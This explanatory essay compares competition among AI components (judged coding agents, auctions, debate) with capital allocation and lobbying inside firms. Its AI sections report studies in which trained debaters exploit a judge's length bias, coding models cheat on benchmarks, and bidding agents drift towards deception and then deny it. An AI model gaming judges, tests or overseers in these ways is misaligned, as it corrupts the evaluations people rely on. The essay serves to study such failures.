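# Internal competition inside AI systems: when rivalry between components improves oversight and when it produces gaming

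## What does it mean for the parts of an AI system to compete?

Parts of an AI system compete when they propose different answers to the same question, bid for the same job or argue opposite sides, and something decides which of them wins. Developers build systems this way mostly because they can't check all of the work themselves and hope that competition will help them check it.

A programmer with a bug to fix can describe it to Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents (language models that can read files, edit them and run commands on their own), and start two agents on it at once. Each agent works separately and produces a patch, a set of changes meant to fix the bug. Once both finish, a third model compares the patches and recommends one, with a comment explaining the choice. Cursor's release notes for version 2.2, *Debug Mode, Plan Mode Improvements, Multi-Agent Judging, and Pinned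 Chats*, introduced this judging step, and people were using it by December 2025. According to a reply on Cursor's user forum, the judge follows the logic of each solution and explores the code to confirm that it is correct, and does not specifically favour short code, a particular style or low cost.

Each of the two agents is a *component*, meaning any part of an AI system that can win or lose against another part. The *principal* is the party whose interests the system should serve, here the programmer and more generally a system's developer or user. The *judge* decides between the rivals, and can be a model, a person or a fixed rule. GitHub's *Pick your agent* describes a service that gives GitHub's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex the same task and lets a person compare the results. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), a survey of automatic bug-fixing systems,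 describes a system that uses a fixed rule: it strips superficial differences from the candidate patches and picks the most common one.

The programmer wants the bug fixed, but the judge has only the patches and whatever files it opens. A component can therefore win by writing a better patch or by writing one that only looks better to the judge. *Gaming* means raising one's chance of winning by exploiting the judge or the rules instead of doing better work. Designers expect some gaming. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) prints the instructions for a model that selects among anonymous candidates. The instructions tell the model to judge correctness and evidence, "not verbosity or confidence", and to treat the candidates' text as data, never as instructions. For web research questions, they add that agreement among candidates proves nothing, and that the selector has no browsing tools and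 cannot verify sources.

In *FunDM* (2026), a model of about eight billion parameters judged runs by a far larger coding model, usually eight per task, and chose the one it predicted would pass hidden tests. Its pick passed on 74 of 100 tasks. How much the judge contributed depends on how many runs worked, since a random pick would also pass some of the time. A judge's access to tools and to the agents' steps seems to matter a good deal. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) reports a comparison in which a judge with both departed from the human majority 0.3% of the time, against 31% for a single language model without that access. A judge that can only choose among attempts cannot prevent every failure, because several attempts can converge on the same plausible but wrong fix, as *EGSS* (2026) points out.

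### Auctions, experts and debates

In an auction, components bid for the right to act. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), each agent in a mixed group bids by writing a plan for the task. The plan's length serves as a signal of cost, partly because long plans fail more often. All the agents then act as a jury and score each plan's value, so each bidder helps score its own plan. The task goes to the agent with the lowest cost minus value. Other auction designs make the winner pay in an internal currency, so a component can lose by bidding too high.

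Components can also compete within a single neural network. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain a set of parallel subnetworks, the *experts*, and a small router that scores them for each piece of incoming text. Only the few experts with the highest scores process it. Training then adjusts those experts on that input and largely leaves the rest alone, so an expert that is chosen for a certain kind of input tends to get better at it and be chosen for it more often. This competition does not require the experts to have goals, and anything like gaming among them would not involve deliberate persuasion.

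In *debate*, two models argue before a judge, usually one weaker than they are. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Both agents see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may have known nothing about expedited passports, but Bob had a reason to bring them up.

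### Reward, and how a model can earn it without doing the work

Cursor's announcement describes a recommendation, which by itself doesn't change the agent that loses. Verdicts have greater consequences when they feed back into training.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, something assigns that answer a number called the *reward*, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds the model gets better at whatever earns reward, which may not be what the developer intended. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, liken the reward to an incomplete contract. A designer can't write everything she wants into a reward, just as an employer can't write every contingency into a contract, so although AI agents are optimizers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

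For some tasks a mechanical check can supply the reward, such as whether a math answer matches the key or a program passes its tests. A summary of a long document has no answer key, so a developer can have another language model score it instead, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on competition-style math problems with a weaker model as its judge. They had an answer key, but in these runs they kept it out of training and used it only to check the judge. The reward went up, but the share of correct answers rose at first and then fell, while the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the key.

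This is *reward hacking*, in which a trained model scores higher on its reward while doing worse at the intended task. It is called *judge hacking* when the model exploits a judge's systematic errors, as it did in that experiment. The model doesn't have to intend to cheat. If the judge tends to accept a certain style of wrong solution, that style earns reward, and training makes it more common.

Mechanical checks also have loopholes. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) finds that on hard problems the leading coding models tend to obtain the answer instead of deriving it. The researchers came across this while collecting difficult tasks for training, when they read through attempts at tasks that models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Some models could tell that they were in a benchmark and still exploited it. The security company Gray Swan now tracks such behaviour across 20 models in its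 *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of the newest, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks.

### Two opposed claims about rivals

The model in the RLAIF experiment had no opponent. One might expect an opponent to make judge hacking harder, because a judge who can't find a flaw may still recognize it when someone points it out. A rival that gains from pointing out flaws will then reveal things that the principal could not have seen alone. Irving and colleagues express the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and add that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

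Kenton and colleagues tested this kind of competition by having their model play both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who criticizes her solution. The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward is the fraction of votes she wins, and Bob's is the remainder, so six votes for Alice give her 0.75 and him 0.25. Every vote Alice wins with a bad solution lowers Bob's reward, so his training favours critiques that win those votes back. The judge's verdicts stayed in line with the answer key for much longer with Bob than without him.

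The same experiment also supports the opposing claim, that rivals learn to win over the judge. In early runs, with no limit on the length of critiques, Bob wrote more and more until he was winning on almost every problem. The judge was biased towards long text, and training had led Bob to exploit that bias. A cap of up to 150 words restored the balance, but it also cut off explanations that might have helped the judge. The researchers now think that without some restriction on the players, debate training probably produces a hacked judge by default.

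*Evolving Deception* (2026) placed language model agents in a competitive bidding arena, without any debate, and let them revise their strategies by reflecting on earlier rounds. Without constraints, the agents drifted towards deception even where honest strategies remained workable. The deceptive strategies carried over to unfamiliar tasks, while the honest ones often failed outside the setting where they developed. Some agents also justified what they had done or denied it. These results may not fully apply to a contest whose judge checks the bidders' statements, since a lie that the judge catches may lose the bid.

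Both claims assume that components get better at whatever wins. They differ on how well a judge can check an objection. If a fault is much easier to check than to find, exposing real faults is a good way to win. But when the judge can't tell real faults from invented ones, inventing them works just as well and is probably easier.

### Rivals under one roof

Competition between AI companies is a different matter, although some of the arguments look alike. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, consider a user who can consult models from several providers, none of which quite shares her goals. In their example, a doctor has several AI advisers. Each prefers good treatment, other things being equal, but also leans towards one manufacturer's drugs. A lean towards one company's drug is a lean away from the others', so if every manufacturer has an adviser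 in the market, the biases cancel in the average. Stated generally, some weighted mix of the providers' utilities *Uᵢ* must come within a small error ε of the user's own utility *u*, up to a constant *c*:

|Σ *wᵢUᵢ*(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε, for every action *a* she might take and every state of the world *y*.

Given this condition, they prove that a user who evaluates all the providers and then sticks with the best one does nearly as well, in equilibrium, as she would with a perfectly aligned model, even if no single provider is close to aligned.

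Within one AI system, a single developer writes the rules, chooses the judge, sets the rewards and can retrain or delete the loser. A company can do none of this to its competitors. The developer also decides how different the rivals are. Alice and Bob in the DeepMind experiment are one model with two prompts, and averaging the outputs of several components does not remove a bias they all share. GitHub's service is a borderline case. Claude and Codex come from companies that compete for customers, but a customer who assigns both to the same task sets up an internal contest and judges it herself.

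Large firms have long run contests of this kind. Outside investors provide the money, headquarters divides it among the divisions, and each division's manager usually wants more. The parts of a firm correspond roughly to those of an AI system as follows.

| Role | In a firm | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Outside investors | Developer or user |
| Judge | Headquarters | A model, a person or a fixed rule |
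| Rivals | Divisions and their managers | Components: agents, debaters, modules, experts |
| Prize | Capital | Compute, control over the next action, or reward |
| Gaming | Lobbying headquarters | Persuasion that exploits the judge's errors |

Economists have a version of the two opposed claims. Matvos and Seru (2011), in *Resource Allocation within Firms and Financial Market Dislocation*, call them the "bright side" and the "dark side" of internal capital markets, and estimate that both operate in American conglomerates. The bright side is winner-picking, in which headquarters uses its authority to move funds from weaker projects to stronger ones. Stein (1995), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, argues that a bank lacks the control rights to do the same. The dark side includes influence costs, the waste and bad decisions that result when managers try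 to influence headquarters instead of working on production.

*The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (Scharfstein and Stein, 2000) describes a chief executive who decides between divisions but is herself an agent of the investors, with interests of her own. She can therefore decide badly even when nobody has fooled her, a complication that matters for AI systems too. The division managers have a fixed amount of time, so rent-seeking, which is effort to capture a larger share of resources without creating more value, leaves them less time for productive work. It is far from obvious whether persuasion involves a comparable tradeoff for a language model.

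The analogy in the table needs testing. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue for it in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when someone delegates work to a party who knows more and wants something else. The worker may hide what kind of worker he is or what he does once hired, and the agency loss is the gap between what the principal intended and what she gets. Rauba and colleagues argue that systems of AI agents meet both conditions. A supervising model doesn't see everything its subordinates have read or reasoned through, and experiments have found models pursuing goals that nobody assigned to them. The authors also respond to the objection that economic models assume a rationality real people lack. They argue that developers train AI agents to optimize an objective, so the assumption may suit these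 agents better than it suits people.

Hadfield and Koh are warier. They think there is too little evidence about whether language models have stable preferences or beliefs, and they doubt that economists can simply relabel their existing models. For example, much of the theory of the firm deals with the consequences of most people disliking work, whereas an AI developer can at least try to design a reward that leaves no motive for shirking. They also expect copies of one agent to make correlated mistakes, which is much less of a problem for a firm with two different division managers.

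## When does competition for a firm's capital put it to better use?

Armen Alchian in 1969 and Oliver Williamson in 1975 made the case for winner-picking. They argued that a firm with several businesses can move scarce money to its best use, partly because headquarters knows those businesses better than outside lenders do. Stein's formal model in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (*Journal of Finance*, 1997) bases the argument on headquarters' control rights.

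Suppose a paper mill and a chain of garden centres can each borrow £1 million against their own assets. A bank may think the garden centres are a much better investment, but if the two are separate companies, it can't also lend the garden centres the £1 million that the mill could borrow. If the bank refuses to lend to the mill, the mill's manager will offer his machines as security to another bank. A headquarters that owns both businesses can borrow the same total of £2 million against all their assets, give all of it to the garden centres, and forbid the mill's manager to pledge his machines to anyone. Stein shows that headquarters can create value through this kind of winner-picking even when it does nothing to loosen the firm's overall credit limit.

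Gautier and Heider note in *The benefit and cost of winner-picking* that ownership also gives headquarters a reason to study its divisions. A banker who finds that the mill's machines would earn more in another use can only suggest the change, whereas headquarters can order it.

### What the argument assumes

*Conglomerate Firms and Internal Capital Markets* (Maksimovic and Phillips, 2006) sets out Stein's assumptions. Managers get private benefits, such as prestige, from running their projects, and they get more from good projects than from bad ones, so they have a reason to overstate their prospects. Investors know this and supply less than the managers ask for, so good projects run short of money when they have to raise it alone. Headquarters can monitor its projects and move capital between them. It can also take some of the private benefits, though this weakens the managers' incentives.

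The chief executive in this model does not have to be selfless. If she enjoys overseeing a large output, she will want to invest more than her shareholders would like. But with a fixed budget, she gets the largest output by funding the most productive projects, so she ranks projects as the shareholders would. The argument fails if she prefers projects that need her particular skills, perhaps because they make her harder to replace.

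Similarly, a judge in an AI system should be able to rank work well even if its objective differs from the developer's, as long as better work scores higher on that objective. A judge biased towards long answers fails this condition whenever the worse answer is longer.

Stein also assumes that headquarters monitors each project less well as it takes on more of them. But a larger set of projects is more likely to include an excellent one. If the projects do not all rise and fall together, a larger set also makes the firm's total income steadier, so the firm can borrow more. The best number of projects balances these effects and may be quite small.

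Focusing on related businesses can help too. To divide a fixed budget, headquarters only needs to rank projects, not know how good each one is. If it overestimates next year's oil price, it will overvalue two oil fields by roughly the same proportion and probably still rank them correctly. The same mistake could easily make it prefer an oil field to a better film studio.

### How good does the judge have to be?

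Imagine two projects that each return 150 or 90 with equal chance, independently of each other, and a headquarters with money for only one. If it chooses at random, it can expect 120. Now suppose that whenever the projects differ, it picks the better one with probability *q*. Both projects return 150 a quarter of the time, both return 90 a quarter of the time, and they differ in the remaining half of cases. The expected return is

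¼ × 150 + ¼ × 90 + ½ × [150*q* + 90(1 − *q*)] = 105 + 30*q*.

A perfect judge, with *q* = 1, gets 135. A judge that is right half the time gets 120, the same as a coin toss, and one that is always wrong gets 105.

So the whole gain from the contest comes from the judge's ability to tell the rivals apart. If *q* is below ½, the firm would do better to draw lots. Even an intelligent judge who responds to presentation will tend to choose weak projects if their managers put more effort into presenting them. Judging also costs money. If headquarters costs 9 to run, it has to be right more than 80% of the time for the firm to do better than it would by drawing lots.

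The arithmetic also shows why a judge's success rate can mislead. In this example, even a perfect judge funds a project that returns 90 in a quarter of cases, because both projects are poor, while a judge who tosses a coin funds a project that returns 150 in half of cases. The same caution applies to the coding judge in *FunDM*. Measuring what a judge contributes requires counting how often it picks the better project when the rivals differ in quality.

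A firm can seldom do this, since it never learns what the project it turned down would have earned. An AI developer can often run both patches against a set of tests, or check both answers against a key, and estimate *q* before using the judge on work that nobody can check. The estimate may be too high if that work is harder to judge.

The same numbers illustrate Stein's point about small sets. With four independent projects instead of two, a perfect judge would earn 146.25. But if having more to read makes the judge less accurate, that advantage can disappear. The judge earns less than a perfect judge of two projects if it picks a good project less than about 79% of the time when the four are a mix of good and bad.

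However, focus has a drawback that the oil-field example doesn't show. Projects in the same line of business tend to succeed and fail together, which leaves headquarters less to choose between. Suppose two related projects differ only 30% of the time, but headquarters always ranks them correctly. It gets 129. With two unrelated projects that differ half the time, and a correct ranking in 75% of those cases, it gets 127.5, so focus does slightly better. But if the related projects always returned the same amount, headquarters would get only 120, even with perfect judgment.

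### Winner-picking can discourage the people who earn the money

So far we have assumed that the money to be divided already exists. In a real firm the divisions earn much of it, and a manager who expects headquarters to take his division's earnings away may not work as hard to produce them. Brusco and Panunzi (2005), in *Reallocation of corporate resources and managerial incentives in internal capital markets*, show that a firm can lose value this way even if it always sends money to the right division.

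The model has two managers, each running a division. Each first works on an existing project that yields one unit of cash if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The manager chooses his effort *e*, which is also the probability of success and costs him *ke*²/2. Then everyone learns which division has the better use for new money. A unit invested there returns *R* + Δ, and a unit invested in the other division returns *R*. Each manager gets a private benefit equal to a fraction *b* of what his own division returns in this second stage, and no benefit from what the other division returns.

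Let *p* be the chance that a manager's division turns out to be the better one. If it is an independent company, it keeps its cash, and each extra unit is worth *b*(*R* + *p*Δ) to him. He works until the cost of a little more effort, *ke*, equals that benefit:

*e* = *b*(*R* + *p*Δ)/*k*.

Under winner-picking he keeps the cash only if his division wins, so his effort falls to

*e* = *bp*(*R* + Δ)/*k*.

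The difference is *b*(1 − *p*)*R*/*k*, where *b* is how much he cares, 1 − *p* is the chance of losing, *R* is the ordinary return he could have earned on his own cash, and *k* is how burdensome effort is.

Headquarters now has less cash but invests all of it in the better division. Adding up the returns from both divisions, their formulas imply that winner-picking beats independence only when

2*p*(1 − *p*)Δ² > *R*².

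For evenly matched divisions, with *p* = ½, the extra return Δ has to exceed about 1.4 times *R*. If one division has a 90% chance of being the better one, Δ has to exceed about 2.4 times *R*. The manager of the division that will probably lose makes little effort to earn cash he expects to be taken away, so headquarters has little to reallocate. Brusco and Panunzi conclude that a firm is more likely to lose value from joining businesses when their prospects are very unequal.

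These thresholds are high because the model makes strong assumptions. Returns do not diminish as a division receives more money, so the winning division gets all of it, and in the basic version the firm cannot use pay to motivate managers. Brusco and Panunzi find that the effect persists even when the firm can pay managers for results.

Gautier and Heider see the problem in the winning division instead. In their example, an electronics firm makes mobile phones and computers, and phones have better prospects. If the phone division's machines break down and the computer division's don't, headquarters moves the working machines to the phone division. The computer manager then loses his job even though he did well, while the phone manager keeps his despite doing badly. A court cannot verify which division's machines made the phones, so a contract cannot stop the phone manager from collecting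 his pay.

Suppose effort raises the chance that a division's machines survive from 40% to 80%, and that the computer manager is working hard. If the phone division stood alone, effort would raise its manager's chance of being paid by 40 percentage points. With the computer division's machines as a backup, phones continue unless both sets break down, so the phone manager's chance of being paid is 96% if he works and 88% if he doesn't. Effort now raises his chance by only 8 points, so his bonus has to be five times as large to get him to work. Headquarters can compensate the computer manager for his losses by paying him more when his machines stay in his division, but it cannot punish the phone manager for being rescued.

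A contract that paid both managers only when both divisions succeeded would avoid this. Gautier and Heider point out that headquarters might then close a division to save on bonuses, and that firms rarely use such complicated contracts.

An AI component with fixed weights will not reduce its effort just because a rival might fix its mistakes. During training, however, reward plays the role that pay plays in a firm. If every component is rewarded when the final output is good, training also reinforces a component whose mistake another one fixed. Comparing the final output with what the system would have produced without that component could help, but it would require more runs.

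### Leaving some money where it was earned

Headquarters could promise not to take all the money a division generates. Brusco and Panunzi cite Rotemberg and Saloner (1994), who showed that a firm can gain by making each division rely on the funds it generates. Headquarters could also promise to leave each division only part of that money, which is easy to add to Brusco and Panunzi's formulas. The table does this for two evenly matched divisions in which a unit of cash returns 2 in the worse division. The totals are in multiples of *b*/*k*.

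| Return in the better division | Total if each division keeps its cash | Total if the winner gets all the cash | Best share to leave where earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5 | 9 | All of it |
| 5 | 24.5 | 25 | About 42%, for a total of 25.5 |
| 6 | 32 | 36 | None |

When the better division is only slightly better, moving money to it reduces effort enough to outweigh the gain. When it is far better, headquarters should move all the money. Between these cases, a partial promise helps, though in this example it adds only about 2% to the total.

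The promise has to be binding because once managers have produced the cash, headquarters no longer needs to motivate that effort and gains by moving all the cash, whatever it said earlier. Managers who foresee this will ignore a promise that headquarters can break, so the firm needs a rule or a reputation that deters headquarters from breaking it.

Competition for money can also encourage effort, because managers who can improve their division's prospects then have a reason to do so. Both models leave this out by treating those prospects as given. Gautier and Heider cite Inderst and Laux (2005), who found that winner-picking can strengthen incentives when divisions are similar. A contest between two coding agents is closer to this case than to that of the phone and computer divisions, because the judge compares the work that the agents are competing to do. The concern that selection will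 reduce effort may therefore not apply to evenly matched components. It is more relevant where one component earns a budget that another may spend.

### Do firms really move money between divisions?

Firms with several divisions may invest differently from specialized firms for many reasons, so economists have looked for events that change one division's cash without changing the other divisions' prospects. Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, used the 1986 fall in oil prices. Cheap oil should not have made Mobil's department stores a worse investment, for example. Yet oil companies cut investment in their non-oil businesses substantially relative to each industry's median. The cuts fell mostly on units that the rest of the company had subsidized in 1985.

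Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, re-examined the same firms and found that most had plenty of cash and few behaved as though they were short of it. He concluded that oil income had not significantly affected their other investments. If he is right, something else must explain the cuts, even though they look like good evidence that oil money had been paying for other things.

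*An Analysis of Divisional Investment Policies* (Shin and Stulz, 1996) covers firms beyond the oil industry, using 16,476 yearly observations of 3,000 diversified American firms between 1980 and 1992. Shin and Stulz tried to predict how much a firm's smallest division would invest from its recent investment, its sales growth, its own cash flow and the other divisions' cash flow. In firms with at least five divisions, the other divisions' cash flow helped predict the smallest division's investment, and its coefficient was twice that of the division's own cash flow. The largest division's investment, by contrast, followed its own cash flow and not that of the others.

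Later studies also find that firms actively reallocate capital internally. *A q Theory of Internal Capital Markets* (Dai, Giroud and colleagues, 2024) cites Giroud and Mueller (2015) and Matvos and Seru (2014) as evidence. Matvos and Seru estimated how far internal capital markets made up for the disruption of outside finance between 2007 and 2010. Firms with several divisions withstood such disruptions better. However one interprets the evidence from the oil companies, it is hard to believe that each division spends only what it earns.

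### Do they move it to the right place?

When a firm's other divisions bring in more cash, a division may receive more money because it has better opportunities, or because it gets its usual share of a larger budget. If headquarters favors the divisions with the best opportunities, a division with better opportunities than its siblings should benefit more from their cash. Shin and Stulz (1998), in *Are Internal Capital Markets Efficient?*, found that how strongly a division's investment followed the others' cash flow did not depend on whether its opportunities were better than theirs. They had earlier suggested bureaucratic rigidity as an explanation, meaning that each division's share of the budget stays much the same whatever its prospects. One weakness of such tests is that outsiders have no market price for a division and must infer its opportunities from its industry.

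Another approach compares what investors think the whole firm is worth with what its divisions would be worth as specialized companies. Suppose a firm has one division that sells 100 and another that sells 200. If specialized companies in the first division's industry are worth 1.5 times their sales, and those in the second's are worth exactly their sales, the divisions should be worth 150 and 200, or 350 together. If the firm trades at 300, it has a conglomerate discount of about 14%.

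That is roughly what Berger and Ofek found in 1995. Maksimovic and Phillips report Berger and Ofek's estimate of the discount as 13–15% of firm value for 1986 to 1991. Berger and Ofek also linked the discount to heavy investment in industries with poor prospects. A division that lost money reduced a diversified firm's value by more than it reduced a specialized firm's, which they read as a sign that strong divisions were subsidizing weak ones. Many economists took the discount as evidence that diversification wastes money.

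But firms choose whether to diversify. A company in a declining industry may buy businesses in other industries because it has few good investments left, and it would have traded at a low price even if it had not diversified. Campa and Kedia (2002), in *Explaining the Diversification Discount*, used three statistical methods to account for this choice. The discount shrank with each method and sometimes turned into a premium.

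Graham, Lemmon and Wolf found a way that a discount could arise without any waste. According to Maksimovic and Phillips, they examined 356 mergers between 1978 and 1995 and found that the acquired companies were already cheap compared with specialized firms in their industries. Adding a cheap company to an ordinary one gives the combined firm a discount, even if the purchase was a good idea. This effect explained most of the discount that appeared around the mergers.

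The data also have problems, because firms report on their own divisions and decide how to group them. In more than 80% of cases, the industry code in the usual database was not that of the division's largest industry. When Belén Villalonga instead used census records of individual business establishments, she found that diversified firms traded at a premium.

These criticisms make the average discount a poor guide to how well headquarters allocates capital, but they do not show that it allocates capital well. Lamont and Polk tried to avoid the problem that firms choose their industries by studying firms whose industries had grown less alike after the firms entered them. They found, in data on 1,987 diversified firms from 1980 to 1997, that firms lost value as their industries' investment rates diverged, even when the firms had not changed industries. Maksimovic and Phillips say that nobody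 has fully reconciled this finding with the work of Campa and Kedia and of Villalonga. The finding does fit Brusco and Panunzi's prediction about unequal divisions.

Even a real discount would not prove that money goes to the wrong division. In Brusco and Panunzi's model, a firm can be worth less than its parts even when every unit of cash goes to the right place. A good decision can also lower the measure. If a firm worth 1.5 times its assets spends 100 on a project worth 110, its owners gain 10, but the ratio of its value to its assets falls.

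Studies that look directly at investment are more encouraging in some settings. Gautier and Heider cite Khanna and Tice (2001) among those who found efficient reallocation. Khanna and Tice found that after Wal-Mart entered their markets, retailers that owned discount stores alongside other kinds of shop matched investment to each division's profitability more closely than companies that ran only discount stores. Stein's model would predict this, since headquarters was comparing similar businesses that it understood.

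Dai and colleagues add a reason to be careful about calling an allocation wrong. In their model, a firm favours its more productive division when it has plenty of cash and its less risky one when it is running out, because a bad year could then force it to raise expensive outside money or sell a division. An observer who looked only at productivity would think headquarters had chosen the wrong division. The result is theoretical and does not measure how much of the apparent misallocation is prudence.

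### What finance chiefs say they do

*The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* (Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes, 2024) reports on a questionnaire sent to 992 diversified firms in Western Europe in 2010 and completed by 115 chief financial officers. Of these, 84% said they at least sometimes moved money from divisions with strong cash flow to divisions with less cash but good investment opportunities, and 52% said they did so often or always.

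Nearly half (47%) also said that they at least sometimes spread money more evenly than financial criteria would suggest. This was more common among the frequent winner-pickers (52%) than among the others (22%). The most important reason they gave was that people inside and outside the firm read a message into how money is allocated. A division that gets nothing, for example, may conclude that headquarters has given up on it.

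Survey answers can't establish that the money went to the right place, and a finance chief has some reason to describe his own decisions as winner-picking. But the answers do show that both kinds of allocation can occur in the same firm, which helps explain why studies of average behaviour disagree.

Competition may also have encouraged more ideas. Among firms whose divisions produced many investment proposals, 94% frequently picked winners, compared with 75% of firms with few proposals. But firms with more proposals may simply have more winners to pick.

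Headquarters also used its own information to allocate capital. Eighty-three percent of the finance chiefs rated strategic information held by top management as very or highly important to these decisions, and 79% gave the same rating to their assessment of the divisional managers' abilities. Only about 70% rated net present value, the standard estimate of what a project is worth today, as highly. Headquarters relied more on its own strategic information in firms where the finance chief saw serious conflicts of interest with divisional managers.

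In practice, about 40% of capital spending, on average, did not need explicit approval from headquarters. Where finance chiefs thought conflicts of interest were large, firms tended to limit a division's investment to the cash it had generated itself. Rotemberg and Saloner recommended this rule to protect managers' incentives, but Hoang and colleagues interpret it as a response to distrust, with headquarters restricting what managers could get by asking.

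## How do rival divisions game the headquarters that judges them?

A firm that limits a division to its own cash presumably suspects that the division's manager could get more by asking. Managers often can, because headquarters depends on them to learn which division has the best use for new money. The people who know most about a division work in it, and they also have the most to gain or lose from where the money goes.

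*Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design* (Milgrom, 1988) explains where this stake comes from. Employment contracts usually don't compensate people for decisions the firm makes after hiring them, and changing jobs is costly. If headquarters cancels an employee's project, he can't simply move to an equally good job elsewhere. So if an executive has discretion over the project, the employee has a reason to spend working time trying to sway her.

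Milgrom and John Roberts develop the idea in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*, edited by Alt and Shepsle (1990). They define influence costs to include the time people spend on influence, the bad decisions that result, and what the firm gives up to restrain it. Candidates for promotion, for example, polish their credentials when they could be doing their current jobs, and other employees try to work out what is on the agenda and how it might affect them. Decisions suffer because people distort or withhold information. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of the US Congress, which relies on the military for information about military spending. Congress knows that rivalry between the services and personal ambition lie behind some requests, but it can't distinguish these motives from real concern about national security.

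### Why headquarters can't just ignore lobbying

A firm could announce that it will ignore all attempts at influence, and Milgrom and Roberts assume that firms do this where they can. But the announcement is hard to believe. Suppose a firm promises to promote its most productive worker. By the time the job opens, the work has already been done, and the firm would do better to promote whoever has the best training for the new job. Workers foresee this and collect qualifications. Headquarters has the same problem when it promises to leave a division's cash alone.

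Managers exaggerate even when headquarters can see through it. Powell (2012), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Firm Boundaries and Organizational Practices*, models a decision maker who correctly anticipates how far a manager will distort the evidence and corrects for it. Suppose everyone knows that managers inflate their forecasts by 5%, so headquarters marks every forecast down to match. A manager who reports honestly gets the same markdown and looks worse than he is. He therefore inflates his forecast too, and wastes time doing so even though headquarters isn't misled.

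In Powell's equilibrium, a manager's effort at influence is the product of four quantities: how many decisions he doesn't control, how much he cares about them, how far he and the decision maker disagree, and how much weight she gives the evidence. Because reliable evidence deserves more weight, a manager has more reason to tamper with it. Powell's decision maker still makes the best use of what she sees, and the only loss is the managers' time. When a judge can't tell how much each party exaggerates, as in the case of Congress, the parties lose time and the judge also makes mistakes.

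### Rules that make lobbying less worthwhile

Milgrom and Roberts (1988), in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*, examine what a firm can do instead. It can limit who may speak to decision makers or take part in decisions, change the decision criteria to favour people who do their productive work well, or pay people directly to spend their time as it wishes. They find that an efficiently designed firm changes access and criteria first, and uses financial incentives only as a last resort.

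Milgrom argues that limiting managers' discretion is most worthwhile where a decision matters a great deal to employees and very little to the firm. An airline, for instance, may not care which of its crews flies to Hawaii, while the crews care very much. Crews will try to win the favor of a manager who assigns the routes. Assigning routes by seniority removes their reason to do so, and the airline loses little by giving up the choice.

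Narrowing pay differences works similarly, since people lobby less over a decision that leaves them about equally well off either way. The 1990 chapter describes Japanese firms that combined lifetime employment for key decision makers with small pay differences within each age group and promotion largely by seniority. This let the firms involve employees in decisions without too much lobbying. Some universities make each school cover its costs from its own revenue. Professors can still complain that the business school is richer, but they have less to gain from complaining when the university can't easily move the money.

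All of these rules cause losses. Some less qualified people get important jobs, good employees leave for higher pay, and managers make decisions without information that someone in the firm had. Milgrom and Roberts count these losses as influence costs too, because a firm without lobbying would not need the rules. Powell adds that a bureaucratic firm may perform badly even though it chose sensibly, since rigid rules may be the lesser evil when its decisions are complex and easy to influence.

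A firm can also find it hard to leave a division alone even when it means to. In late 1980 the conglomerate Tenneco bought Houston Oil and Minerals and planned to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston had been paying key people large bonuses tied to production, but a Tenneco executive said that the firm had to "ensure internal equity" in pay. Within a year Houston had lost 34% of its management, 25% of its exploration staff and 19% of its production staff. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that either Tenneco's executives thought they could safely cut generous pay or employees elsewhere in the firm wanted the same bonuses, but they can't tell which. In both cases the trouble began with an executive who had the authority to intervene, and no Tenneco executive would have had that authority if Houston had been a separate company.

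Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992), in *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes*, argue that the prospect of decline and layoffs creates extra influence costs in firms with several units, because people who fear for their jobs have strong reason to lobby. Selling a division removes headquarters' authority over it, which helps explain why firms tend to sell units that perform poorly. In their model, managers waste time trying to persuade headquarters not to shrink their divisions, but headquarters still allocates capital correctly.

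### Why a weak division might get too much capital

If lobbying only wastes time, it can't explain why a firm would overinvest in a weak division. A manager who can extract something extra from the firm could take it in cash, which would leave the investment budget unchanged. Scharfstein and Stein's explanation of why he might get capital instead depends on the chief executive's interests as well as the manager's.

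Their firm has two divisions and operates for two periods. In the first period, each manager has a fixed amount of time *h*, which he splits between productive work *e* and rent-seeking *r*. He seeks rents by making himself attractive to other employers, for example by going to industry conventions and accepting needless speaking engagements. His division produces θ*f*(*e*), where θ measures its productivity. He also gets private benefits equal to a small fraction γ of that output.

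In the second period the chief executive divides new capital between the divisions. A division that receives *I* produces θ*k*(*I*), and its manager again enjoys a fraction γ. He now knows the business well enough that output would fall if he left. His outside offer is worth *g*(*r*), which is higher the more time he spent courting it. To keep him, she has to satisfy a retention constraint:

*w* + γθ*k*(*I*) ≥ *g*(*r*).

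His cash wage *w* and the benefits he gets from running the division must together be worth at least as much as his outside offer. She can meet this constraint by raising his wage or giving his division more capital.

The manager anticipates all this when he divides his time. If he courts an offer at all, he continues until the last hour adds as much to the offer as it costs him in benefits from neglected work, so that *g*′(*r*) = γθ*f*′(*h* − *r*). Courting an offer is worthwhile only if

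*g*(*r*) > γθ[*k*(*I*) + *f*(*h*) − *f*(*h* − *r*)].

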